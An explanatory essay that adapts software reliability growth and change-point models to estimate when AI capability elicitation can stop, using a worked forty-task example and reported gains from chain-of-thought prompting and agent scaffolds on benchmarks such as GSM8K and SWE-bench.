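# Change-point reliability growth models and sudden gains from new ways of eliciting AI capabilities

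## Discovery curves, stopping rules and the elicitation of AI capabilities

Software reliability growth models are statistical models of how testers find faults in a program. Testers plot the running total of faults found against the effort spent, which gives a discovery curve. The curve usually rises quickly at first, then flattens as new faults become rarer. Fitting a formula to it gives estimates of how many faults remain, how often the program will fail in use, and how much more testing it needs to reach an acceptable reliability. The method dates back to the 1970s, and *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reports more than a hundred such models.

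Some reliability growth models have a change-point, where the curve's parameters take new values because the testers brought in a new tool or the code changed. Similarly, the measured ability of an AI model has more than once risen sharply, with no change to the model, when someone found a better way to use it. Examples include asking it to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and wrapping it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. Training models to reason at length before they answer brought another rise. Whether reliability growth curves can represent such jumps depends on their assumptions.

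### The Goel–Okumoto curve

Many of these models treat the finds as a non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP), a random counting process whose expected rate of events changes over time. The count starts at zero. What happens in one stretch of time is independent of what happened in any other. In a very short interval Δt the chance of one find is λ(t)Δt, where λ(t) is the rate at that moment, and the chance of two or more is negligible. These conditions settle the whole distribution. The number found by time t is Poisson with mean m(t), which is the rate added up from 0 to t:

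P(N(t) = k) = m(t)^k · e^(−m(t)) / k!

Choosing a model therefore comes down to choosing m(t).

Goel and Okumoto made the first such choice, and *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) sets out what they assumed. The expected number of finds in the next instant is proportional to the number of faults still there. With a for the total that endless testing would find, and b for the detection rate (the chance per unit of effort that any one remaining fault comes to light), that is dm/dt = b(a − m). The remainder a − m then shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so it equals a·e^(−bt), and

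m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The same curve also follows from assumptions about individual faults. Suppose the program contains a Poisson-distributed number of faults with mean a, and the time until each one is found is independent and exponentially distributed with rate b. Because b is the same for every fault, all faults are equally hard to find. The model also assumes that testers repair each fault at once without creating new ones and that, apart from these repairs, the program and the way of testing it stay the same.

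Real projects violate all of these assumptions. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (Mičko, Chren and Rossi, 2022) describes how. Repairs introduce new faults, which testers are less likely to catch because they retest less thoroughly than they first tested. Developers keep adding code throughout the test period, and an hour of testing is not equally effective every week. Even the direction of the resulting error is hard to predict, since new features can make the curve bend less and repeated test runs can make it bend more. The paper then fits nine models to about 384,000 defect reports from 88 open-source projects. The Goel–Okumoto model had a mean R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.935, compared with 0.979 for the best model, a log-logistic curve.

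Those numbers make the fit look more impressive than it is, because a cumulative count can only go up and almost any smooth rising curve will follow it closely. Prediction is a harder test, and an evaluator deciding whether to stop needs a model that predicts well. In an earlier comparison that Mičko and colleagues summarise, the Weibull model did well on fit but had the worst predictive power of the models tried.

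### A rule for stopping

Testing costs money, and so do the faults that testers miss. Okumoto and Goel turned this into a stopping time in 1980. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, write the expected cost of releasing at time t, for software with a life of length T, as

c(t) = c1·m(t) + c2·[m(T) − m(t)] + c3·t.

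Here c1 is the cost of a fault found before release, c2 the larger cost of one found after it, and c3 the cost of a day's testing. Waiting one more day moves some faults from the expensive pile to the cheap one, at a price of c3. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(c2 − c1)·m′(t) = c3,

so testing should stop on the day when its expected finds, times the saving on each, only just pay for the day. For the Goel–Okumoto curve m′(t) = ab·e^(−bt), and solving for t gives

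t* = (1/b) · ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

This is a minimum because the finding rate falls steadily, so a further day of testing saves more than it costs only until t*. If ab(c2 − c1) is smaller than c3, the logarithm is negative and even the first day of testing costs more than it saves.

Substituting t* into the remainder a·e^(−bt) gives c3/[b(c2 − c1)] as the expected number of faults left when testing stops. This number does not depend on the total a, so under this rule a program with more faults takes longer to test but is expected to have the same number left at the end.

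Dalal and Mallows reached the same result in 1988 without needing a value for a, the expected total number of bugs. Their rule compares the count so far, k, with a threshold that rises over time, and stops testing once (c3/(c2 − c1))·(e^(bt) − 1)/b is at least k. Substituting the expected count a(1 − e^(−bt)) for k gives the formula for t*. A later note with the same title as their paper, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, applies the rule to simulated data with 1,250 bugs, where catching a bug early saves only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stops testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 remaining. Stopping then is exactly right given the costs, though it looks careless, because the stopping time in any rule of this kind depends heavily on the costs.

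In practice, testers don't know a or b, so they estimate them from the faults found so far, usually by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed record most probable. With n faults found by time t, the estimated total is n/(1 − e^(−bt)), which is the count so far divided by the estimated share of faults already found. That share depends on the estimate of b, so an error in b also produces an error in the estimated total. Nagaraju and Fiondella also show that stopping the first time a refitted model recommends it can be costly.

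### From faults to tasks

Elicitation means using prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training to get an AI system to perform a task as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. An evaluator who skips this work will report that a system cannot do things that a determined user could later get it to do. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to evaluate their models with elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises under-elicitation, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*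 (2025).

The evaluation organisation METR (2024) published example guidelines that include a qualitative stopping rule for elicitation. The evaluators work on a set of development tasks, identify the main causes of failure, fix them, and repeat. They must fix every "spurious" failure, meaning one that hides an ability without limiting it, such as a refusal or a bug in the agent's code. They must also have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five biggest if new types keep appearing after that. Then they run the held-out test tasks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR called the recommendations informed guesses, and the choice of five is plainly a matter of convenience. The declaration also covers only what one team knows, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much improvement remains, which a growth model is meant to provide.

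The same model can describe elicitation. Finding a fault corresponds to showing for the first time that the system can solve a particular task, and testing effort is measured in days of elicitation work. The total a is the expected number of tasks that elicitation would ever show the system solving, and b is the chance per day that the system first solves any given one of the remaining tasks. Release is the point when the evaluator stops and other people start to rely on the result. The loss from a missed task is whatever results from believing that the system could not do it.

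This is a convention, because solving a task repairs nothing. It teaches the evaluator something about the system but makes the system no safer or better. The assumption of perfect repair then only requires the evaluator to count each task once, at its first success, and keep it on the list even if a later set-up fails at it. The evaluator must define success in advance, since a language model's answers vary from run to run and solving a task once in a hundred attempts is a different finding from solving it every time.

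The remaining assumptions fit elicitation less well. Tasks differ in difficulty far more than the model allows. The easy ones are solved first, so the curve flattens early, and a fit that treats all tasks alike will tend to underestimate the total. Solutions also arrive in clumps. One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. After that bug is fixed, the agent may solve a dozen more tasks within a day, which an NHPP treats as very unlikely.

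The Goel–Okumoto model also assumes that the method stays the same. In software testing, a new method interrupts the usual work, but elicitation consists of changing the method by trying one prompt or tool after another. The curve can still apply only if these changes are many and small, so that they average out to a steady detection rate b, and chain-of-thought prompting was not a small change.

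### What exists for AI systems so far

No published work appears to have fitted a reliability growth model, with or without a change-point, to elicitation data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews the use of these models on failures in AI systems. Growth there still means that failures become rarer as developers repair the system, but a repair can now mean retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening a control on what an agent may do.

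Their main worked example uses 479 "disengagements" (exits from autonomous mode) by four companies' self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2% a month, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for counts that scattered about twice as widely as a Poisson process permits. If solved tasks arrive in clumps, a Poisson model could likewise show a trend that isn't there.

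A second case in the review is an image classifier under deliberate attack. The researchers counted misclassifications over rounds of retraining and fitted growth models with covariates, which are recorded conditions, such as the strength of the attack, that can raise or lower the modelled rate of discovery. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes the public repository holding the data, gives the general form of these models. A covariate is a natural way to handle a change of method that the tester knows about and can measure. For agents built on language models, Pan and colleagues find that nobody has the necessary long log of events from the field together with the amount of use and the version of the system.

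The closest mathematical link is in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models a single run of an agent as a chain of steps ending in success or failure. Take the simplest chain, with one working state, a chance μ of success at each step and a chance ε of fatal failure. The probability of having succeeded by step d is

[μ/(μ + ε)] · [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d].

Suppose the chances of success and failure at each step both go to zero, with failure becoming much rarer than success. If the number of steps d grows so that dμ tends to cΛ, where μ is the chance of success at each step, the first factor tends to one and the rest tends to 1 − e^(−cΛ). This is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 1. The result gives some support for using the curve for AI agents, but it measures effort in steps within one run of one fixed agent, not in days of human work on many tasks, and it was checked only on simulated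 and controlled traces.

Other work addresses when to stop testing without fitting a curve. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. Ecologists have long studied the same problem when estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The bound holds at every moment simultaneously, so a developer can check it after each test and stop when it is low enough, with a set probability of being wrong. The method does not use the parameters a and b or assume that failures are equally easy to find. It does require a fixed system and tasks drawn from a fixed mix, which can be unknown. Under those conditions, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall. A better scaffold makes a different system, so the chance can rise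 again. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also applies optimal stopping to language model evaluations, but it aims to save test questions and repeated runs. Five repetitions of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each require a million calls to the model.

### An evaluator with forty tasks

An invented example makes the rule concrete. An evaluator has one model and a large suite of tasks. With the present methods, elicitation would eventually show the model solving 40 of them, so a = 40. The detection rate is b = 0.05 per day, which makes the average wait for any one task 20 days. A missed task costs ten testing days more than a found one, so (c2 − c1)/c3 = 10. For a dangerous ability that figure could be far too low; ten keeps the arithmetic easy. Then

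t* = 20 · ln(40 × 0.05 × 10) = 20 · ln 20 ≈ 60 days.

| Day | Expected tasks found | Expected to remain | Discovery rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 31 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 38 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

At day 60 the evaluator expects to find one new task every ten days, and each is worth ten days of testing, so further testing just breaks even. If the model is right, the number of tasks left to find is Poisson with mean 2, so there is a 14% chance that none are left and about the same chance that four or more are.

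Doubling the cost of a missed task delays the stopping day by only 14 days. If a missed task cost 100 testing days more than a found one, the evaluator would test until day 106 and leave an average of 0.2 tasks unfound. However high the cost, the formula does not allow for a forty-first task that the present methods cannot reach, because *a* counts only the tasks those methods would find if testing continued forever.

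Such tasks do turn up. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Suppose that by day 60 the evaluator has found 38 tasks and the curve is nearly flat, and that on day 61 someone builds a better scaffold and solutions start coming in again. Can a change-point represent that jump once it has happened? And what could the evaluator have known about it on day 60?

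## What a change-point model allows to shift

A change-point can represent the new solutions that start arriving on day 61 if the right parameter can change. Either the total a or the detection rate b can take a new value at the change-point τ. If only b changes (a rate shift), testers find the same faults, but sooner or later than they otherwise would have. If a changes (a total shift), testers can find faults that the earlier way of testing would never have found. The main line of published models, from 1993 to 2026, shifts the rate and keeps the initial number of faults fixed.

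### The rate-shift curve

Goel and Okumoto's equation, dm/dt = b(a − m), still holds on each side of the change-point, with b1 in place of b up to τ and b2 afterwards. Up to τ, the share of faults still hidden is e^(−b1 t). By τ it has fallen to e^(−b1 τ), and from there it shrinks at the new rate, so at a later time t it is e^(−b1 τ) · e^(−b2(t − τ)). Subtracting this share from one and multiplying by a gives the expected number found:

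m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b1 t)) for t ≤ τ

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b1 τ − b2(t − τ))) for t > τ

The slope of the count jumps at τ from b1(a − m(τ)) to b2(a − m(τ)), while the count itself stays continuous. A method that quadruples the detection rate therefore quadruples the number of faults found per day at that moment, however many faults remain. The curve still levels off at a, and further change-points add terms to the exponent without changing that limit.

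Inoue and Yamada, in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, model a change-point at τ by rescaling the time after it, replacing t with τ + (t − τ)/g, where g is a constant. If g is 0.25, each day after the change counts as four of the old days, which for the Goel–Okumoto curve means b2 = 4·b1. The same rescaling works for any discovery curve, but it only brings testers sooner to points that the old curve would have reached anyway.

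Their example is Windows software in which testers found 39 faults in 21 days. On day 17 the project changed the tester and added staff. The estimate of g is 0.25, though it rests on only four days of testing after the change. Inoue and Yamada also altered the Poisson model. In the ordinary version there is always some chance that no faults remain (14% for the evaluator on day 60), which makes the average wait for the next fault infinite. Their version always leaves at least one more fault to find. That may be reasonable for a large program, but it is an odd assumption for a list of forty tasks.

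### Why the rate changes

M. Zhao introduced change-point analysis to software and hardware reliability in 1993, according to the literature review in *Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP* (2026). The analysis addresses abrupt rises or falls in the failure rate, which can occur when a project changes its operating environment, testing strategy or resource allocation. Chang published a paper in 2001 on estimating the parameters of an NHPP with a change-point. In *A change‐point perspective on the software failure process*, Zou (2003) argued for such models generally because many factors affect testing, and a team is unlikely to hold all of them steady for a whole project.

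Also in 2003, Shyur let two quantities change at τ: the detection rate, and the rate at which repairs introduce new faults. The effect of those new faults is easiest to see without a change-point. Suppose the program starts with A faults and each fault found brings α new ones on average. By the time testers have found m faults, A + αm have existed, so

dm/dt = b[A − (1 − α)m],

and the count levels off at A/(1 − α) instead of A. With 300 initial faults and α = 0.05, testers would eventually find 316. If α changes at τ, the ceiling changes too, so Shyur's model does contain a kind of total shift. It works only through repairs, though: the extra faults are ones that programmers have just created. Solving a task repairs nothing, so α has no literal counterpart in elicitation. The nearest thing would be a solved task that teaches the evaluators a trick, which then makes another task solvable.

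Huang (2005), in *Performance analysis of software reliability growth models with testing-effort and change-point*, gives practical reasons for a change in the rate. The rate depends on the testers' skill, the program's size and how easy it is to test. A manager short of a reliability target may also bring in an automated tool, a new technology or more people. Huang combines the change-point with a measure of testing effort. The exponent then contains the total effort so far instead of the time elapsed, so a week with twice the work counts double.

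When a second tester joins the first, finds per day may double while finds per person-day stay the same. A curve plotted against days then has a change-point that disappears when the curve is plotted against effort. Part of Inoue and Yamada's fourfold increase may be of this kind, since the project added staff. An evaluator has the same choice of units. Doubling the attempts per day shifts the rate on a plot against days, but perhaps not on a plot against attempts.

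The detection rate per unit of effort can also fall at the change-point. In *Software reliability growth model with change-point and environmental function*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2006) report the parameters of Huang's model for two older records of software failures. The rate dropped by 14% in one record and by 69% in the other.

*Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP* separates finding a fault from correcting it (the initials in its title stand for the fault detection and fault correction processes). A fixed proportion of faults are simple, and programmers correct them at once. The rest join a queue, and the number corrected per day is proportional to its length. The detection and correction rates both change at a known change-point. The initial number of faults, the proportion that are simple and the chance that a fault brings a new one all stay the same. In the paper's worked example,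 which starts with 300 faults, extra testers arrive on day 50 and raise the detection rate from 0.10 to 0.15 a day and the correction rate from 0.06 to 0.09.

If every fault is simple and no repair creates new ones, this model reduces to the rate-shift curve above, which is probably enough for AI evaluation. The queue would be useful only if apparent solutions had to wait for someone to check that they were genuine. In that case, a burst of discoveries and a burst of checking could look alike in the records.

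### Tying the later rate to the earlier one

A rate-shift model usually treats b1 and b2 as separate unknowns, so data from before the change give no information about b2. Zhao and colleagues object that this discards useful information, because the same people often test the same program on similar machines before and after the change, so the two rates ought to be related. They relate the rates through an environmental factor, the rate before the change divided by the rate after it. When both rates are constant, this factor is Inoue and Yamada's g.

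The idea came from the step between testing and use. Pham and colleagues had used a constant ratio to convert the failure rate in the test laboratory into a failure rate in the field. Zhao and colleagues applied it to two phases of testing and let it vary with time. To estimate it, they divided each week's finds by the estimated number of faults remaining, which gives a detection rate for that week. In two data sets this rate tended to rise after the change-point, which they put down to more effective use of testing strategies and tools, so the factor tended to fall. They described the fall as

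g(t) = B·e^(−δt),

where B and δ are constants. The rate after the change is then (b/B)·e^(δt), where b is the highest rate that the testers were approaching before it. Adding this up from τ to t and putting it in the exponent gives

m(t) = m(τ) + (a − m(τ)) · (1 − exp[−(b/(Bδ)) · (e^(δt) − e^(δτ))]).

If a team has measured the factor on an earlier version of the program or on a similar project, it can work out the later rate before collecting any data after the change. That would be attractive for elicitation, because an evaluator who knew that a scaffold had quadrupled the discovery rate on three earlier models could reasonably expect a similar increase on a fourth.

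There are two reasons to be cautious about the factor. The weekly rate has the estimated number of remaining faults in its denominator, so if the estimated total is slightly too low, the denominator approaches zero near the end of testing and the rate seems to climb. In the first data set, the fitted value of δ was 0.0000001, which makes the factor practically constant.

The fixed total is a larger problem. The equation restarts at τ with a − m(τ) faults left, and the paper assumes that no new ones appear. In the first data set, the curve that Zhao and colleagues chose for the weeks before the change levels off at about 113 faults, while their model of the whole record has a total of 374. In the second data set, the two figures are 80 and 140. This does not prove that the total changed, because a curve fitted to a few early weeks can easily level off too soon. But a model that kept the early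 estimate of the total and changed only the rate could not have accounted for most of the faults that testers found later.

### Letting the total change

To allow for a total shift, let a take the value a2 after τ. The equation becomes dm/dt = b2(a2 − m), and the count starts from m(τ), the number that testers expected to have found by then. The remainder a2 − m again decays exponentially, to (a2 − m(τ))·e^(−b2(t − τ)) at time t. Hence

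m(t) = m(τ) + (a2 − m(τ)) · (1 − e^(−b2(t − τ))) for t > τ.

Setting a2 equal to the old total a gives back the rate-shift curve. Otherwise the remainder just after the change has two parts:

a2 − m(τ) = (a − m(τ)) + (a2 − a).

The first part is what the old methods had not yet found, and the second is what the new method has made reachable. The formula gives both the same detection rate, b2. This is convenient but probably wrong for elicitation, because the last two tasks on the old list remain unfound after sixty days of work, while some of the newly reachable ones may be easy.

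Keeping b2 constant also assumes that discoveries come fastest on the first day after the change and slow down from then on. A new scaffold seldom works best on its first day, since the team has to fix its bugs and learn how to use it. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, may describe this better. *A heterogeneous single changepoint software reliability growth model framework* allows the curve to have different shapes before and after τ, such as exponential before and S-shaped after. A drawback of this flexibility is that a slow start after the change can hide the size of the shift for a while.

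### Code that grows during testing

The total number of faults in software does change, most obviously when developers add code. Dalal, who had worked out a stopping rule with Mallows in 1988, took up this case with McIntosh in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (1994). They write that people commonly assume code stays frozen during testing, and that this assumption is usually unwarranted. Developers deliver a large system in parts and add fixes as they go. Dalal and McIntosh tried their method on a real system that received a substantial amount of new code during testing. The testers had running charts of the net benefit of testing and of the estimated time still needed.

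A simple version of such a system shows how it relates to the formulas above. Suppose that a block of code arrives at τ with an expected number of new faults a′, and that testers find old and new faults at the same rate b. The expected number found after τ is the sum of two Goel–Okumoto curves, the second of which starts late:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) + a′(1 − e^(−b(t − τ))).

This is the total-shift formula with a2 = a + a′ and an unchanged rate. If the new code is easier or harder to test than the old, each curve needs its own rate b, and the two no longer combine into this formula.

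Very large projects add code repeatedly. *Covariate software defect detection models to explicitly characterize changepoints* (Steakelum, 2022) gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose mission software schedule has several overlapping blocks. Steakelum, Nagaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate Software Defect Discovery Models to Explicitly Characterize Changepoints*, point out that conscious decisions, such as deciding to test new functions, cause these change-points, while the usual models search for them in the data after testing is over. Their alternative explains the surge in defect discoveries through recorded quantities, including estimates of software size, the share of code the tests have exercised and defect density. If past code had one fault per thousand lines, a new block of 50,000 lines can be expected to add about 50 faults.

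An evaluator also knows when the team switched to a new scaffold, but has no measure like the count of lines. The length of a scaffold's code is a poor predictor of how many more tasks it will let a model solve, so the evaluator may know exactly when the shift happened but not how large it is.

Models for successive releases treat each version as a new object of testing. The review in *Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP* describes one, by Garmabaki and colleagues, in which a new version can inherit the faults that testers failed to remove from the one before. If the second release comes out at τ, it starts with the inherited remainder a − m(τ) plus a′ faults from its new features. The expected number found in the second release alone is then

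m₂(t) = [a − m(τ) + a′] · (1 − e^(−b2(t − τ))).

The right-hand side is the second term of the total-shift formula, so the mathematics hardly differs. But the count restarts from zero with each release, and the testers keep a separate record of what they have found in each version.

A new scaffold differs from all these cases because it leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The faults in a new block of code did not exist before it was added, so the old estimate of the total could have been correct for the old program. But the model could already have solved the extra tasks on day 60 if someone had used it properly, so anyone who took the total of 40 as a fact about the model alone was mistaken from the start.

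### Day 60 again

By day 60, when the better scaffold becomes available, the evaluator from the earlier example has found 38 of an expected 40 tasks, at a detection rate of 0.05 a day. Missing a task instead of finding it is still as bad as spending ten extra days on testing.

Suppose first that it causes a rate shift and raises b to 0.2, a fourfold increase like the one in Inoue and Yamada's data. Discoveries go up from 0.1 to 0.4 a day. With s for the number of days after the change, the stopping rule becomes

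10 × 0.2 × 2 × e^(−0.2s) = 1, so s = 5 · ln 4 ≈ 7 days.

In that week the evaluator can expect to find 1.5 more tasks. A better scaffold would find them faster, but with the expected total, a, fixed at 40, no new method can be expected to add more than 2. The 2 is an average, but the chance that ten or more are left is only about 1 in 20,000, so if the team solves ten new tasks in the first week, the rate-shift model with a total of 40 has failed.

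Suppose instead that the total goes up to 70 and the detection rate stays at 0.05. Now 32 tasks remain, and discoveries run at 1.6 a day, sixteen times the rate just before the change. The rule gives

s = 20 · ln(32 × 0.05 × 10) = 20 · ln 16 ≈ 55 days,

so the evaluator should continue until about day 115. The expected number left will then be 2, the same as it was on day 60 under the old methods. The scaffold might also do both things at once, as the last row of the table supposes.

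| From day 60 | Discoveries per day at the change | Expected found by day 67 | By day 74 | By day 115 | Further days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (a = 40, b = 0.05) | 0.1 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 0 |
| Rate shift (a = 40, b = 0.2) | 0.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 7 |
| Total shift (a = 70, b = 0.05) | 1.6 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 68.0 | 55 |
| Both (a = 70, b = 0.2) | 6.4 | 62.1 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 21 |

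A sharper jump in findings can require less extra testing than a smaller one. When both the total and the rate go up, the evaluator finds 30 tasks in the first two weeks and can stop after three weeks, because the higher rate means the new tasks are found quickly. When only the total goes up, finding the same number of new tasks takes almost two months.

The first two kinds of shift differ this sharply only because the change came late. On day 14, 20 of the 40 tasks were still unfound. With a fourfold rate shift that day, 15 of them would have been found in the following week instead of 6, which would have looked like a breakthrough on a graph. A burst of solutions is good evidence for a larger total only when the old curve has already flattened near its ceiling.

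### Matching changes in AI systems to the models

The table below gives a first guess at a suitable form for several kinds of change. The guesses are based on what each change leaves unchanged, and nobody has tested them by fitting these models to elicitation data.

| Change | What stays the same | Candidate form (provisional) | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff, or more attempts per day | Weights, prompts and tools | No change-point, with effort in person-days or attempts | New staff may bring new ideas |
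| New prompt | Weights and tools | Rate shift | The old prompts may have had almost no chance on some tasks |
| New tools or a new scaffold | Weights | Total shift, with b also free to change | The tools may only speed up what the model could already do |
| Changed weights, through fine-tuning or reasoning training | The list of tasks | A new release with its own curve | Training may bring out an ability that a prompt could also have brought out |

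A new prompt is a natural candidate for a rate shift when the model already solved the tasks occasionally. If a model gets the right answer once in fifty attempts and a request to reason step by step raises that to one in five, evaluators find out sooner that it can solve the task. Tools can change the total number of tasks the model can solve. A model without internet access can't do a task that requires reading a web page, whatever the prompt and however many the attempts. Many scaffolds change both the rate and the total. They give the model a command line, which makes new tasks possible, and they let it check its work and try again, which raises its chances on tasks it could sometimes do before. For these scaffolds, the general form with both a2 and b2 free is safer, though it adds one more parameter to estimate.

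The release models describe a change in weights better than the single curve does, because the evaluator is now testing a different system. Training can also take abilities away. Suppose a model has solved 38 tasks, and after further training it solves 33 of these and 12 others. The list of tasks solved at least once grows from 38 to 50, but the new model can solve only 45 of them and the old one only 38.

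If a new prompt fails on five old tasks, the evaluator can go back to the old prompt for those five, so a single model can still do everything on the list. After a change of weights, only someone who has both versions can go back. In that case, 50 is the right figure for judging what a user could do with both versions, and 45 for judging the new model by itself.

The discovery curve cannot separate these cases because a cumulative count never goes down, even if the retrained model fails some of the 38 old tasks. Software testers handle the equivalent problem with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on each new version. An evaluator can likewise run the retrained model on all 38 old tasks, with as much care as the old model received, and record the losses separately from the gains.

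## How large the jumps from new elicitation methods have been

Some new methods have tripled a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks, without changing the model. Researchers measure these gains by running the same model under an old method and a new one. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves with one attempt at each, whereas the total a counts every task the system would ever solve. A tripled score could therefore reflect a large change in a, b or both.

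### Chain-of-thought prompting

GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Researchers used to give a language model such problems after a few example questions, each with only its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to eight such examples, so that the model would write out its own working before answering. The share of problems solved rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, and from 15.6% to 46.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The weights, the test problems and the rule for choosing each next word stayed the same.

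The answers did get longer, and a longer answer lets a model do more computation. To test whether that explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had another Google model, LaMDA, write a row of dots before each answer. It scored 6.4% with the dots, 6.5% with the ordinary prompt and 14.3% when it wrote out its working before the answer. It scored only 6.1% when the working came after the answer, so the gain depended on writing real steps first.

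The gain also depended on the task. PaLM's score rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems with several steps, but stayed at 94.1% on problems that need a single operation.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got a similar effect without any examples (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. On MultiArith, one version of GPT-3 then scored 78.7% instead of 17.7%, and its GSM8K score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. These rises start from a weak method, though. With eight ordinary examples, the same model scored 33.8% on MultiArith, so an evaluator who had tried those would have seen a rise of 45 points instead of 61.

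Another result from Kojima and colleagues suggests that a poor baseline can exaggerate a gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they ended both prompts with "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% without the reasoning and 52.3% with it. The original 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that the first prompt often failed to produce a yes or no that the marking program could read. METR calls this kind of failure spurious, and fixing it looked like a 42-point gain in reasoning.

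### Scaffolds for software tasks

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The system has to change the code to fix the problem, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works. In the first baselines, reported in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a search program picked files that shared words with the report, and the model then had to write its fix in one attempt without running any code. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. At one common setting, the search picked none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Giving Claude 2 the right files raised its score only to 4.8%, so poor search explained few of the failures.

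In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) instead let the model work in a loop, where it gets the result of each command before issuing the next. Their scaffold has simple commands for finding files, viewing them a hundred lines at a time and editing them. With the same weights, GPT-4 Turbo went from solving 1.31% of tasks to 12.47%, or from about 30 tasks to 286. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

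On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% with retrieved files, 11.0% with a plain command line without the special commands, and 18.0% with the full scaffold. More than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model run commands and see the results.

The same scaffold helped Claude 3 Opus much less. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 3.79% to 10.46%, a factor of less than three, compared with almost ten for GPT-4 Turbo. An evaluator who carries over a multiplier from an earlier model, as Zhao and colleagues proposed for software testing, could easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

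### Newer models under different setups

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that by October 2026 the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in a cleaned-up successor to SWE-bench. They also ran three models under three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Small gaps don't show that scaffolds have stopped mattering, since a model that already scores 96% can gain only four more points.

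The gaps between scaffolds are still wide where scores are low. *SWE-Test* (2026) asks models to find inputs that trigger a particular branch of a program, a step in finding security flaws. Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.7% in a neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its developer's own, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.0% in the neutral scaffold and 13.3% in its developer's. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold, so a lack of activity does not explain its lower score there. These percentages are based on few successes. Kimi-K2.6 found 1 successful input in the neutral scaffold and 10 in its developer's, and Qwen3.7-Max found 0 and 8.

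Results for a single model also vary widely in the public records of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of almost 30 percentage points. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points. This was not a controlled comparison, because different teams submitted the entries at different times, and the entries may mix two versions of the model under inconsistent labels. Some pairs of scaffolds also ranked in the opposite order when the model changed.

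Newer models' scores also depend on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. It also reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. On a smaller version of that benchmark, individual models' scores varied by up to nearly 48 points.

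*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is closer to an experiment, with predictions registered beforehand. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning, with three attempts per question. For Claude Opus 4.7, changing the scaffold moved the score on the harder questions by 28 points, or by 14 if runs hit by a software defect count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were only 4 and 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

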